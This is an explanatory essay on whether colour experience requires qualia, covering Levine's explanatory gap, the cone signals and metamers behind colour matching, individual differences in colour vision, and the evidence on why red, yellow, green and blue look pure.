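# Whether colour experience needs qualia, and what the neuroscience of colour vision shows

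## What does it mean to say that colour experience needs qualia?

Philosophers use the word qualia (singular *quale*) for the qualitative side of experience, such as how coffee tastes, how a stubbed toe hurts, or how red looks. Charles Sanders Peirce brought the word into philosophy in the nineteenth century, and colour has become the standard example. Vision scientists know a good deal about how the eye and brain sort light, but philosophers disagree about whether that knowledge, once complete, would explain how colours look. Those who think it would leave something out sometimes say that colour experience needs qualia. This claim can be read in several ways, and many people accept it on one reading and reject it on another.

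### Four things to explain

Take someone with normal colour vision who looks at a ripe tomato in daylight. The tomato reflects light into the eye, receptors in the retina respond, and signals travel to the cortex. The person calls the tomato red, picks it in preference to a green one, and finds that its colour is more like a strawberry's than a lime's. The tomato also looks a certain way to them. A scientist or philosopher might want to explain any of four things about this case:

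- which colours the person can tell apart, and what they do as a result;
- how colours resemble and differ from one another, as red is closer to orange than to green;
- why the brain process that occurs when they see the tomato goes with this look and not with the look of a lime;
- why any experience accompanies the process at all.

Telling colours apart is the most tractable problem. David Chalmers, in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), counted discrimination, categorisation and verbal report among the "easy problems" of consciousness. He meant that they were comparatively easy, and he expected the details to take a century or two of difficult work. Each problem concerns a function, a job that some system performs, and finding the mechanism that does the job explains the function. Chalmers used the gene as a comparison. Someone who granted that DNA stores and transmits hereditary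 information, but complained that nobody had explained how it is a gene, would have misunderstood what "gene" means.

Colours resemble one another in hue, saturation and lightness. Hue is the kind of colour, such as red, green or bluish red. Saturation is the strength of the hue, high in a fire engine, low in a pastel, and zero in black, white and the greys. Lightness is how close a colour is to white or black. Surface colours arranged by all three fill a solid. In the best-known version, the Munsell solid, lightness runs up the central axis, hue is the angle around the axis, and saturation is the distance from it. The solid is lopsided because yellows reach their highest saturation at a higher lightness than reds and blues do. People can also distinguish more steps of hue between blue and red than between yellow and green, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted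 Qualia*. Dark yellow looks like a different colour, brown, whereas dark blue still looks blue.

These are facts about how colours look, and scientists can explain at least some of them. Horst (2005), in *Modeling, Localization and the Explanation of Phenomenal Properties*, examined what scientists had explained at each stage in the history of research on colour vision. He treated the Munsell solid itself as an orderly description of the data. He was impressed by the explanation of its shape, which comes from the properties of cells early in the visual system and covers, for example, why there is a pure yellow but no pure orange. But he found no explanation of why there are visual qualia or why they have the character they have. On his reading of the science, neuroscientists can explain something about appearances, but explaining their pattern does not explain everything about them.

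Writers often conflate the question of why a colour looks the way it does with the question of why it looks any way at all. An answer to either might leave the other open. Kind (2026), in *Qualia*, reports that many philosophers think even a complete neuroscience would not explain why a brain process gives rise to one set of qualia "as opposed to another or to no qualia at all".

### Levine's explanatory gap

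The debate over qualia involves three views of the mind. Physicalism, or materialism, is the view that everything about the mind is physical, so a complete physical account of someone seeing red would leave nothing out. Dualism is the view that some mental properties are not physical. A dualist may agree that brain processes cause the sensation of red but deny that the sensation is a brain process. Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, much as a program is the same program on different machines. A functionalist can also be a physicalist, and functionalism was the most popular form of physicalism in the early 1980s.

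Joseph Levine named the explanatory gap in *Materialism and Qualia* (1983), starting from an argument by the philosopher Saul Kripke. Heat is the motion of molecules, and a physicalist might similarly say that pain is the firing of C-fibres, a type of nerve fibre. On Kripke's theory of reference, such identities are necessary if they are true, yet both seem as if they could have been false. With heat, we are really imagining some other phenomenon that affects the senses as heat does, which explains the impression away. That explanation fails for pain, because whatever feels like pain is pain. Kripke concluded that pain is not the firing of C-fibres. Levine drew the weaker conclusion that the identity may well be true but leaves something unexplained.

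He used heat as his example of a complete explanation. People knew heat by its effects, such as expanding the mercury in a thermometer and making some gases rise, before they knew what it was. Physics and chemistry let us understand how moving molecules could produce these effects, which leaves nothing more to understand about heat except the sensation of warmth. That sensation raises the same problem as pain and colour.

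Let R be the physical account of what happens when someone sees red, including the wavelengths, receptors and processors involved, and let G be the corresponding account for green. Levine claims that R does not explain why a person looking at a ripe McIntosh apple has that kind of experience rather than the kind they have when looking at a cucumber. His evidence is that one can imagine G underlying the experience of red just as easily as R. This idea is closely related to the inverted spectrum, the old puzzle about two people who behave alike although red looks to one as green looks to the other.

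Levine considered the objection that explanations have to stop somewhere. He was content to accept the value of the gravitational constant as a brute fact, since it does not follow from any more basic law. Why not accept in the same way that R goes with the look of red? He answered that consciousness appears only in highly organised physical systems, and that a physicalist should expect facts at that level to follow from facts lower down. It would be odd for a physicalist to accept a brute fact about something as complicated as a visual system. This answer is reasonable but not conclusive. Levine admitted that he had no theory of what makes a connection intelligible, so his argument depends heavily on the comparison with heat.

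If the gap is real, it is unclear how anyone could find out which physical state the experience of pain is, even if it is identical with one. Levine raised this problem using an alien that shows every sign of pain but has no C-fibres. Nothing in the human case shows how similar the alien's insides must be to ours for it to feel what we feel. The same problem arises for a creature that sorts tomatoes as people do but has a different kind of eye and brain.

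None of this refutes physicalism, and Levine did not intend it to. But according to Closer to Truth's *Levine's Explanatory Gap*, his later work increasingly questions whether physicalism can meet the demand. R and G are only labels for stories that Levine did not tell, which may be why it is easy to imagine exchanging them. Hardin (1998), in *Philosophy and Color*, quoted the passage about apples and cucumbers to argue against it.

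The example of the apple and the cucumber concerns which particular look a colour has, whereas Chalmers asked why there is any look at all. He asked why a sensation of vivid red comes with a visual system's discriminating and categorising light, when all that processing might have gone on "in the dark". He held that this question, unlike the complaint about the gene, does not rest on misunderstanding a word. Some functionalists whom Levine described answer the two questions separately. They hold that the right functional organisation is enough for having qualia, while the physical material that carries it out determines which qualia one has. On their view, two people could be functionally alike and both conscious, but apples could still look different to them.

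### The thin and the thick sense of "qualia"

Stating any of these questions requires only a thin sense of "qualia", in which the word means whatever an experience is like for the person who has it, with no theory of what that is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy introduces this sense with the example of a person who sees patches of vermilion, crimson and turquoise one after another. Seeing the crimson patch is unlike seeing the turquoise one and more like seeing the vermilion one. The experience of crimson therefore has some property that the other two experiences lack, and that property is a quale. Few people have reason to object to qualia in this sense.

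The thick sense adds a theory about what qualia are like. *Quining Qualia* (Dennett, 1988), which argues that there are no qualia, summarises the traditional view as holding that they are ineffable, intrinsic, private and directly apprehensible in consciousness. In the case of the tomato, "ineffable" means that no description could convey its red to someone who had never seen the colour. "Intrinsic" means that the experience has its quality regardless of what caused it or which other experiences it resembles, as an object has its mass regardless of its surroundings while its weight depends on gravity (the comparison is Kind's). "Private" means that no outside test could establish that the tomato looks the same to someone else. "Directly apprehensible" means that the person knows how the tomato looks without having to work it out and, on some versions, without any possibility of error.

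Other writers' definitions fall in between. Michael Tye, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia*, distinguishes four senses. In the sense he thinks has perhaps become most common, qualia are intrinsic features of experience that do not represent anything, and they may or may not be physical. Frank Jackson invented the case of Mary, a scientist who has complete physical knowledge of colour vision but has never seen a colour. He used the word "qualia" for features that no amount of purely physical information includes, so on his definition physicalism is false if there are any qualia. Tye advises caution when a philosopher says there are no qualia. The advice is sound, because even Dennett grants that conscious experience has properties and denies only that they are special in the ways the tradition claims.

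Because "qualia" has several senses, an argument can easily shift from one to another partway through. Someone might reason, "The tomato looks a certain way to me, so my experience has a quale. Qualia are intrinsic and private. Physical science deals only with relations and with what anyone can observe, so it cannot explain my experience." The first step is true in the thin sense, but the second needs the thick sense, and the fact that the tomato looks some way does not support it. Critics of qualia can make the same mistake. A critic might show that nothing in the brain is ineffable and private, conclude that there are no qualia, and then declare that nothing remains to explain once we know how people sort and name tomatoes. The critic has refuted a theory about how the tomato looks but has not yet addressed the look itself.

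That diagnosis assumes that the thin sense has a content of its own, which some philosophers deny. Frankish (2012), in *Quining diet qualia*, argues that if qualia are stripped of their intrinsic, ineffable and subjective character, nothing is left for the word to refer to. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, complains that "qualia", "phenomenal property" and "what-it's-like-ness" are technical terms that philosophers define in terms of one another. Schwitzgebel, in *Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage*, tries to avoid this circularity by using examples. His positive examples include the visual experience of black text on a page, the coloured swarm that appears when one presses on closed eyes, a vivid emotion and a dream. His negative examples include fingernail growth, growth hormone release, and a display that an experimenter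 flashes and masks too quickly for anyone to see. He defines conscious experience as the obvious thing that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

Schwitzgebel adds that such experience need not be ineffable, intrinsic or private, and his best guess is that it is generally none of these. This seems enough to let people ask the four questions about the tomato without assuming the answers. But it leaves open that what the examples have in common is only a disposition to make certain judgements, which is the possibility that interests Frankish.

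### Something to explain, or something to add

"Needs" is also ambiguous. It may mean that an account of colour vision is incomplete until it covers how colours look, or that a theorist must add qualia to the physical and functional facts to give a complete account.

Dennett and Chalmers both compare qualia with the vital spirit that biologists once invoked to explain life. Dennett wants talk of qualia to arouse the same suspicion that talk of a life force would arouse in biology today. Chalmers replies that experience cannot be discarded in this way, because it is among the things a theory has to explain. Each seems right about one sense of "qualia". The look of a tomato is part of what has to be explained, but the claim that this look consists in an intrinsic and private property is a hypothesis that needs an argument.

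Even if the look of a colour needs explaining, we may not need to add anything to our list of basic things to explain it. Physicists explained heat without adding it to theirs. Chalmers thinks experience will not be explained this way, and proposes further principles that connect it with physical processes without reducing it to them. It is not obvious what such an addition would explain in vision science. *Colour and the Problem of Consciousness*, a post on the Brains Blog, argues that qualia play no role in scientific explanations, so anyone who denies that objects are coloured because their colours play no such role should worry about qualia for the same reason. To predict whether two lights will match, for example, a scientist refers to receptors and neural signals. The case for adding qualia therefore has to rest on the particular look of each colour, or on the fact that colours look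 any way at all.

The main positions are these:

- Dualists hold that the qualities of colour experience are real and non-physical, and that a complete theory must include them in addition to the physical facts.
- Physicalists who accept the gap often trace it to our concepts, and say that we think about one and the same brain state in two ways that no explanation connects.
- Functionalists about qualia hold that for an experience to have the look of red is for it to play a certain causal role.
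- Representationalists hold that what an experience is like depends entirely on what it represents, such as the colour of a surface.
- Structuralists about qualia hold that the quality of an experience consists in its relations of likeness and difference to other experiences.
- Some philosophers place colours in objects, as Byrne and David Hilbert do when they identify colours with types of reflectance, that is, with ways in which surfaces reflect light of different wavelengths.
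- Byrne (2006), in *Color and the mind-body problem*, holds that if there is a hard problem at all, it is how to reconcile the everyday picture of the world with the scientific one.
- Illusionists hold that experiences seem to have qualia in the thick sense but have none, and that the seeming is what needs explaining.

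## What does the eye do with light, and what does that explain?

The light that reaches the eye from a ripe tomato has a spectrum, which is the amount of light at each wavelength. Visible wavelengths run from about 400 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) at the violet end to about 700 at the red end. Daylight contains all of them, and the tomato reflects a different fraction of each. Multiplying the amount of daylight at each wavelength by the fraction reflected gives the spectrum of the light that leaves the tomato, which is mostly long-wavelength. Under a tungsten bulb the same tomato sends a different spectrum to the eye, because the bulb emits relatively little short-wavelength light.

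The retina at the back of the eye contains rods, which work in dim light, and cones, which work in daylight. People with normal colour vision have three classes of cone. Stockman's *Cone spectral sensitivities, colour matching functions and individual differences* gives their peak sensitivities as 566 nanometres for the long-wavelength (L) cones, 541 for the middle-wavelength (M) cones and 441 for the short-wavelength (S) cones. The common names "red", "green" and "blue" cones are misleading because each class responds to a broad range of wavelengths. The L and M ranges overlap by more than 85 per cent, according to King's College London's *Do we see colour the same way?*, so outside the laboratory any light that excites one also excites the other.

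### From a spectrum to three numbers

A cone contains pigment molecules that absorb photons, the particles of light. A photon's wavelength affects how likely a molecule is to absorb it. Once a molecule has absorbed the photon, however, the effect on the cone is the same whatever the wavelength was. Vision scientists call this univariance. It means that a cone's response to a light depends on a single total:

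L = Σ N(λ) × l(λ)

Here N(λ) is the number of photons that arrive at wavelength λ, l(λ) is the fraction of them that the L cones absorb, and Σ means the sum over all wavelengths. The M and S totals are calculated the same way, with different fractions. The fractions below are invented round numbers that roughly follow the shape of the real sensitivity curves.

| Wavelength | L cones absorb | M cones absorb | S cones absorb |
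|---|---|---|---|
| 450 nm | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| 550 nm | 10% | 10% | 0% |
| 580 nm | 9% | 6% | 0% |
| 630 nm | 4% | 1% | 0% |

Suppose someone had only M cones. If 1,000 photons arrive at 550 nanometres, the cones absorb 100 of them. If 10,000 arrive at 630 nanometres, the cones again absorb 100. Most people would see a green light and a much stronger red one, but this person could not tell them apart, because no later stage of the visual system could recover the difference. Adjusting the intensity of any light could make it match any other, so this person could sort lights only by brightness.

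Comparing two classes of cone gives some information about wavelength that does not depend on intensity, although neither class gives any by itself. The M cones absorb 100 photons from each light, while the L cones absorb 100 from the green light and 400 from the red one. The ratio of L to M is therefore 1 to 1 for green and 4 to 1 for red. Making either light brighter raises both counts but does not change their ratio.

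### Why different lights can match

A physicist who measures a light every 10 nanometres from 400 to 700 gets 31 numbers, but the cones produce only three totals. Many different spectra must therefore produce the same three totals. Lights that differ physically but produce the same totals are called metamers, and they look the same. With the invented fractions, for example, a pure yellow light matches a mixture of green and red light.

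| Light | L | M | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow: 2,000 photons at 580 nm | 180 | 120 | 0 |
| Green part of the mixture: 1,000 photons at 550 nm | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Red part of the mixture: 2,000 photons at 630 nm | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Green and red together | 180 | 120 | 0 |

The mixture contains no light at 580 nanometres, so a spectrometer would distinguish it from the yellow light, but a person could not. The two would still match if the same light were added to both. For example, adding another 1,000 photons at 450 nanometres to each would bring both sets of totals to 190, 130 and 100.

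The same algebra explains why colour matching has three dimensions. Suppose an observer tries to match a test light by adjusting the intensities of three coloured lamps. The mixture must produce the same L, M and S totals as the test light, which gives three equations in three unknowns. These have exactly one solution, as long as no mixture of two of the lamps matches the third. Sometimes the solution requires a negative amount of one lamp, so the experimenter adds that lamp's light to the test light instead. A person with two classes of cone needs only two lamps. Screens also depend on this. A phone can show the colour of a tomato without reproducing its spectrum, because three kinds of coloured light can produce the same cone totals.

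### Subtracting one cone signal from another

Neurons in the retina combine the cone signals before sending them to the cortex through the lateral geniculate nucleus, a relay deep in the brain. Burstein, Reid and colleagues (2023), in *Pattern forming mechanisms of color vision*, report that colour scientists agree on two independent pathways at this stage, called the cone-opponent channels. One carries the difference between the L and M signals, L−M, and the other carries the difference between S and the sum of the other two, S−(L+M). A separate luminance signal, roughly L+M, carries information about a light's intensity but very little about its wavelength.

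The yellow light from the last example can be compared with a green one of 1,500 photons at 550 nanometres:

| Light | L | M | S | L−M | S−(L+M) | L+M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow, 580 nm | 180 | 120 | 0 | 60 | −300 | 300 |
| Green, 550 nm | 150 | 150 | 0 | 0 | −300 | 300 |

These lights have the same luminance and the same value of S−(L+M), so they differ only in the L−M channel. The calculation is simplified. Real neurons give the cone classes different weights and respond to changes from the background, so a neutral grey background, rather than a green light, produces zero in both opponent channels.

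Vision scientists use the two channels as the axes of a colour space called DKL space, after Derrington, Krauskopf and Lennie. If luminance stays fixed, any change of colour from the background is a direction in a plane. In Burstein and colleagues' model, the cosine of the direction's angle gives the strength of the L−M signal, and the sine gives the strength of the S−(L+M) signal. A light at 0 degrees drives only L−M neurons, one at 90 degrees drives only S−(L+M) neurons, and one at 45 degrees drives both equally. Distance in this space represents a difference in cone signals, not how different two colours look. Burstein and colleagues warn against confusing these axes with Hering opponency, the claim that colours appear along red-green and blue-yellow axes, because the two sets of axes only roughly agree.

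The L and M cones have such similar sensitivities that their signals rise and fall together across almost any scene. Sending them separately would mostly send the same information twice, so the eye subtracts one from the other. Suppose the two signals vary by the same amount and have a correlation of 0.98. Their sum then carries 99 per cent of the total variance and their difference carries 1 per cent, and the sum and difference are uncorrelated. The difference contains the information that the L cones add to that from the M cones, and the retina can amplify it without also amplifying what they share.

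Principal component analysis is a general method that replaces correlated signals with uncorrelated combinations of them, ranked by how much of the variance each carries. Applied to cone signals from natural scenes, it gives approximately a sum of all three signals, a difference between S and the other two, and a difference between L and M. These are close to the luminance signal and the two cone-opponent channels, although the method makes no assumptions about neurons.

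Lee, Wachtler and Sejnowski (2000), in *Color Opponency Constitutes a Sparse Representation for the Chromatic Structure*, applied a stricter method, independent component analysis, to natural scenes. This method looks for signals that are as statistically independent as possible, not merely uncorrelated, and its axes need not be at right angles. It produced light-dark, blue-yellow and red-blue axes. Lee and colleagues concluded that opponency results from the spectra found in nature and not only from the overlap between the cones' sensitivities. That seems right for opponent coding in general. But many people would have expected a red-green axis instead of the red-blue one, so the study is weaker evidence that natural spectra explain the particular subtractions the retina performs.

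### Colour blindness and the red and green pigments

People with deuteranopia have no working M cones. On the invented figures, 1,000 photons at 550 nanometres and 2,500 at 630 both give totals of 100 for L and 0 for S, so someone with deuteranopia cannot tell the two lights apart. Someone with normal vision can, because the M totals are 100 and 25. People with protanopia lack L cones and have a similar difficulty. Neither group has an L−M signal, because it requires both types of cone.

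Milder forms are more common. People with deuteranomaly have three classes of cone, but the sensitivity of their M cones is shifted towards that of the L cones. Stockman describes one observer whose M cones had shifted by 19.8 nanometres, leaving about 5 nanometres between the two peaks instead of the usual 25. Such a person has a weak L−M signal and rejects some matches that other people accept. If their M cones absorb 9 per cent of photons at 580 nanometres and 2 per cent at 630, the yellow light gives an M total of 180 and the mixture of green and red gives 140, so the two no longer match.

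Stockman reports that in the UK, 1.5 per cent of men have deuteranopia, 5 per cent have deuteranomaly, and 1 per cent each have protanopia and its milder form, protanomaly. These add up to 8.5 per cent of men, compared with 0.46 per cent of women. The rates differ because the genes for the L and M pigments are on the X chromosome. Women have two X chromosomes but men have only one, so a man has no second copy of these genes if his are faulty.

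All the cone pigments contain the same light-absorbing molecule, 11-cis-retinal, inside a protein. The L and M proteins differ at only fifteen amino acids, and according to Stockman, about five of these affect which wavelengths the pigment absorbs. Earlier researchers had estimated how far each one shifts the absorption, with the largest shift about 14 nanometres, but they had no detailed structure to show how the amino acids produced these shifts.

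In July 2026, Nagoya Institute of Technology (2026) announced that its researchers and their colleagues had obtained such structures from the crab-eating macaque, a monkey whose colour vision closely resembles ours. The team put amino acids from the red pigment into the green one and measured how its absorption changed. Three substitutions accounted for nearly all of the 30-nanometre difference between the pigments: serine for alanine at position 180, tyrosine for phenylalanine at position 277, and threonine for alanine at position 285. (The gap is 30 nanometres in the pigments themselves, which in humans peak at 560 and 530 according to Katayama and Kandori (2015), in *FTIR study of primate color visual pigments*. Measurements at the front of the eye give different peaks partly because the light passes through the lens and other tissue first.)

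The substitutions hardly change the shape of the retinal molecule, but they change the electric field around it, and so the energy a photon needs to activate it. *Structural insights into spectral tuning and retinal exchange in cone visual pigments* (Ohashi, Katayama and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind the announcement, attributes most of the shift to the threonine at position 285, which places a hydroxyl group (one oxygen atom and one hydrogen atom) near the retinal. The team studied macaque pigments, which are a good but imperfect stand-in for human ones, and imaged them before light had activated them. *Cryo–electron microscopy structures of human cone visual pigments* (Peng, Li and colleagues) describes all three human pigments in their presumed active state.

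Scientists can use these results to trace the ability to pick out a red tomato among green leaves to a few atoms. The hydroxyl group helps separate the L and M sensitivities, which makes an L−M signal possible, and the tomato would be much harder to find without that signal.

### Why people with normal vision disagree about matches

At a work meeting, people compared the pictures from two cinema projectors side by side. Everyone agreed that the colours were the same except one film-industry professional, who found them very different. According to RexMolón's *Por qué vemos colores distintos en la misma pantalla*, the display consultant John Frith took the case to researchers at University College London, who discovered that this viewer had a previously unnoticed red-green deficiency. Andy Rider, one of the researchers, has the same condition and learned of it only at about 35, when he joined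 the university's colour vision laboratory. In 2026, Rider, Frith and Stockman published a study of why modern displays produce such disagreements, including among people who are not colour-blind.

Metamers, which are lights that match despite having different spectra, can vary from person to person. Two displays match only if they produce the same cone totals, and those totals depend on the viewer's cones. Suppose one person's L cones absorb 5 per cent of photons at 630 nanometres where another's absorb 4. The mixture of green and red then gives the first person an L total of 200, while the yellow light still gives 180, so the two lights don't match for that person. Neither person is mistaken. Displays that use narrow bands of wavelengths, such as laser projectors, tend to make these differences between viewers larger. A broad band averages over many wavelengths, but a narrow one may fall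 where a small shift in someone's sensitivity greatly changes absorption.

For a deuteranomalous viewer, Stockman's model predicts discrepancies of 42 per cent in red and 14 per cent in green between a xenon projector and a laser projector. Between a young viewer and an old one, on a display with a very wide range of colours, it predicts discrepancies of 18 per cent in blue and 6 per cent in each of red and green. Displays with a wider range of colours generally produce larger discrepancies, though not always. *Evaluating color consistency between the LCD display and varied wide color gamuts* (2026) similarly reports that predictions for viewers aged about 24 became much less accurate when they were based on an age more than 30 years out, especially for laser projectors.

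The lens and the macular pigment, a yellow pigment in front of the central retina, filter light before it reaches the cones. Their density varies from person to person, as do the density of the cone pigments and the wavelengths they absorb most strongly. *Individual Colorimetric Observer Model* (Asano, Fairchild and Blondé, 2016) represents a person with normal colour vision by eight such quantities. Stockman describes fifteen people with deuteranopia who all had the same L pigment, but whose measured sensitivities varied widely at short wavelengths. Most of that variation disappeared once the researchers corrected for the lens and macular pigment.

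Researchers can also work backwards from the colour matches a person makes to that person's cone sensitivities. Stockman and his collaborators asked observers to adjust sets of three coloured LEDs until each mixture matched a standard white. One person's settings produced thirteen whites with different spectra. Since all thirteen looked the same to that person, they must all have excited each cone class by the same amount, and the researchers searched for the sensitivities that came closest to making this true. They did this with 100 people aged 8 to 79.

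The differences that Stockman measures show up in behaviour, and he can trace them to the eye. They show that "normal colour vision" covers people who see somewhat different sets of lights as the same. An inverted spectrum would be another kind of difference, because two people whose spectra were inverted relative to each other would accept exactly the same matches, and no experiment with projectors would reveal that they differed.

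### Do cone signals explain how a match looks?

Of the four things to explain about the tomato, cone signals best explain which colours a person can tell apart. They explain why certain lights match, why colour-blind people confuse certain colours, and why one viewer at a meeting disagreed with everyone else. Some of these explanations are precise enough to predict the result for a particular person. Cone signals also partly explain how colours resemble one another, since three totals allow colours to vary in only three ways. But the distance between two colours' cone signals does not measure how different the colours look, and a three-dimensional colour solid could have many shapes.

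When two metamers excite the cones identically in the same setting, the later stages of the visual system receive the same input, so the lights should look the same. A dualist can accept this as readily as a physicalist, as long as the dualist thinks that the same brain state always produces the same experience. The explanation shows that the yellow light and the mixture look the same, but it doesn't show what that look is, because they would match just as well if both looked blue.

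Even the ordinary appearance of a colour depends on more than the cone totals at one point. Ewald Hering's example was black ink on a white page. If the page reflects 90 per cent of the light and the ink 2 per cent, then in a room with 100 units of light the page sends 90 units to the eye. Outdoors, with 10,000 units, the ink sends 200, more than twice as much as the white page did indoors, but it still looks black. Edwin Land, the inventor of instant film, met the same problem when he tried to make a colour version, and in 1959 he argued that there were more basic laws behind the classical laws of colour mixing. He also claimed, wrongly, that there were only two types of cone, but he was right that colour-matching data do not predict appearance.

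The cones respond to the page as well as to the ink, and neurons that compare neighbouring areas could explain why the ink looks black in both places. More neuroscience may fill this gap in the account of the cones, so it would be a mistake to treat the ink as evidence for qualia.

The opponent channels pose a harder problem for explaining how colours look. A retina that computed M−L instead of L−M would carry the same information just as efficiently, and its owner could distinguish exactly the same lights. Human retinas contain cells of both kinds. Neither the arithmetic nor the efficiency argument explains why a positive value of L−M should go with the look of red rather than green. Levine's R and G can now stand for fairly detailed accounts of what a tomato and a lime do to the eye, but so far these accounts do little to stop someone from imagining the two looks swapped. They also don't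 explain why either fruit should look any way at all.

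## Why do red, yellow, green and blue look pure?

Orange looks like a mixture of red and yellow, but red does not look like a mixture of orange and purple. Colour scientists call a red, yellow, green or blue that seems to contain no other hue a unique hue. No property of the light sets these hues apart. A yellow can look free of red and green even when it is made by mixing red and green light. The cones do not set them apart either, since there are three classes of cone and four unique hues. Purity is a fact about how colours look, so it is a good test of whether vision science can explain such facts.

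### Hering's two claims

Ewald Hering, the physiologist who gave the black ink example, noticed that some pairs of hues never seem to mix. There are reddish blues and greenish blues, but people do not report reddish greens or yellowish blues. He explained this with two claims that later writers often treated as one.

One claim, about appearance, is that people can describe any colour completely by how reddish or greenish, how bluish or yellowish, and how blackish or whitish it looks, and that they need these terms to do it. The other, about physiology, is that the nervous system contains three processes, one for each pair, and that each can respond in either of two opposite ways but not both at once. On this account, a yellow looks pure when the yellow-blue process responds and the red-green process is in balance, while orange looks mixed because both processes respond.

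Hering's claim about how colours look could be true even if his claim about physiology is false. People might describe colours in terms of red, yellow, green and blue because they learned to as children. The brain might also contain opponent processes that run along different axes from Hering's, as the cone-opponent channels in the retina do.

### Cancelling one hue with another

Hering's theory had little experimental support until the 1950s, when two psychologists at Eastman Kodak found a way to measure the opposition between colours that it describes. Hurvich and Jameson (1957), in *An Opponent-Process Theory of Color Vision*, reasoned that if yellow and blue are opposites, the right amount of blue light should exactly remove the yellow from any yellowish light. If the test light looks orange, the observer adds blue light until the mixture looks neither yellow nor blue, which leaves a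 red. The amount of blue light needed measures how yellow the orange was. Similarly, the amount of green light needed to remove the red measures how red it was.

Hurvich and Jameson measured two observers' colour responses across the spectrum and drew two curves for each observer, one for red-green and one for yellow-blue. The red-green curve crosses zero at a pure blue and again at a pure yellow, and the yellow-blue curve crosses zero at a pure green. The curves also give the proportions of a mixed hue. If a light has a yellow response of 30 and a green response of 10, its hue is three-quarters yellow and one-quarter green.

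The method seemed to confirm both of Hering's claims. Observers found the task easy and largely agreed about which light was pure yellow, as his claim about appearance predicted. Physiologists were also beginning to find nerve cells in fish and primates that some wavelengths excite and others inhibit.

But the method assumes that red, yellow, green and blue are the hues to cancel. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Artificial psychophysics questions classical hue cancellation experiments*, showed how much the results depend on this assumption. They gave the task to a computer program whose model of the visual system returned its three input numbers unchanged. For each wavelength, the program searched for the amounts of four cancelling lights that would turn the test light grey. It produced curves very like the human ones whether the input was cone signals, signals already in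 opponent form, or the red, green and blue values of a digital image.

The algebra of matching explains this, because the amounts of light needed depend on the cones and on the cancelling lights. How a later stage processes the totals makes almost no difference, provided it keeps all of them. When Vila-Tomás and colleagues changed the wavelengths of the cancelling lights, the curves looked less and less like the human ones. The closest curves came from lights near the blue, green, yellow and red that Hurvich and Jameson had chosen.

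Vila-Tomás and colleagues conclude that the curves are not evidence about the processes inside the observer, not that the unique hues themselves result from the choice of lights. This seems right, and it means that hue cancellation is not evidence for Hering's physiology. The claim about appearance also loses some support, because the experiment cannot show that people need these four hues to describe colours. Jenny Bosten and Alex Boehm found that participants rated colours as proportions of teal, purple, orange and lime as reliably as they did with red, yellow, green and blue.

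### Where the retina's axes point

If the L−M channel were Hering's red-green process, any light that left L−M at its neutral value would look neither reddish nor greenish. But lights that change only the S-cone signal leave L−M neutral, and they look purple when the signal goes up and yellow-green when it goes down. They therefore vary in red and green about as much as in blue and yellow. *The Verriest Lecture*, Webster's (2020) review of his own research, also reports that the L−M axis runs from red to blue-green. Unique blue and unique yellow lie roughly midway between the L−M and S-cone axes, and only unique red lies close to either axis.

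Later stages in the brain could recombine the cone-opponent signals into red-green and yellow-blue ones, and several researchers have proposed how. The mismatch therefore refutes only the version of Hering's physiology that places his processes in the retina.

Webster and John Mollon had people look at a light that changed back and forth along one direction in colour space. Afterwards, colours along that direction looked less saturated, and other hues seemed shifted away from it. This happened for whatever direction they picked, which suggests that the brain has many channels tuned to different hues. If these channels overlap, no light can drive just one of them, so driving a single channel cannot be what makes a hue look pure. Webster acknowledges that two channels might produce the same aftereffects if their tuning changed. But recordings from the cortex support the existence of many channels,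 because the hues that cells respond to most strongly vary much more there than in the lateral geniculate nucleus, the relay between eye and cortex.

White is easier to explain physiologically than the four pure hues. Webster and a colleague looked for the light that leaves no coloured aftereffect because the eye is already adjusted to it. This light was close to the one people called white, both in central vision and eight degrees to the side, even though the macular pigment screens only the central cones. The special appearance of white therefore corresponds to a state of balance in the visual system, but nobody has found a comparable state for pure yellow.

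### Looking for pure hues in the brain

In 2008, Stoughton and Conway published the first report of a neural basis for the unique hues. They found that cells in part of the macaque temporal lobe preferred unique red, green and blue, though not yellow. Mollon objected that the colours they used would also have strongly excited cells at an earlier relay in the visual pathway. A later study with more evenly spaced colours found cells tuned to most hues.

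The best human evidence comes from *A neural signature of the unique hues* (Forder, Bosten and colleagues, 2017). Its 23 observers first picked out their own versions of eight hues: the four unique ones and orange, lime, teal and purple. The researchers then recorded voltages at the scalp while each person saw these colours one at a time. A wave called the P2, which peaks over the back of the head about 230 milliseconds after a colour appears, came earlier for the unique hues than for the others. Two waves that precede the P2 showed no such difference.

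This timing matters because the P2 comes after the first stages of visual processing, and researchers have linked it to processes including attention, memory and language. Forder and colleagues argue that naming cannot easily explain their result, since orange and purple also have common names and people responded to them just as quickly. That is a fair point, but all the observers were British English speakers who had presumably grown up with the same ideas about primary colours. The result also depends somewhat on the analysis. Forder and colleagues found a clear effect of hue (p = 0.0003) after correcting each person's timings for the position of the hue in colour space. The effect was much weaker in the uncorrected timings (p = 0.048) and would have missed the threshold of 0.008 that they set for the corrected ones, although the direct comparison of unique with other hues still showed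 a difference. A replication in people with a different colour vocabulary would be more useful than further analysis of these data.

Other features of colour appearance do show up early in the cortex. Hue changes faster with direction in colour space among yellowish colours than among bluish, greenish or magenta ones, which cone-opponent signals do not predict. The brain-imaging study *Neural origins of hue asymmetries* (Macyczko, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) found that differences in perceived hue predicted responses in early visual areas better than differences in cone-opponent signals did. But this finding concerns differences between hues and does not identify any hue as pure.

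### Do all people find the same hues pure?

People are consistent about which hues they find pure, even when their eyes change, apparently because the brain keeps recalibrating itself. The lens yellows with age and lets through less short-wavelength light, but the hues that look pure to an older person stay about the same. After cataract surgery the world looks very blue at first, and over weeks or months the light that looks white drifts back towards what it was before the surgery.

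People nevertheless choose quite different lights as pure. According to Hering's physiology, pure yellow and pure blue both occur where the red-green process is in balance, so someone whose red-green process weights the cones unusually should choose an unusual yellow and a correspondingly unusual blue. But Webster reports that the hues vary independently, so someone's choice of yellow is little help in predicting their choice of blue. He takes this to mean that hues are more like separate categories than like positions on two scales.

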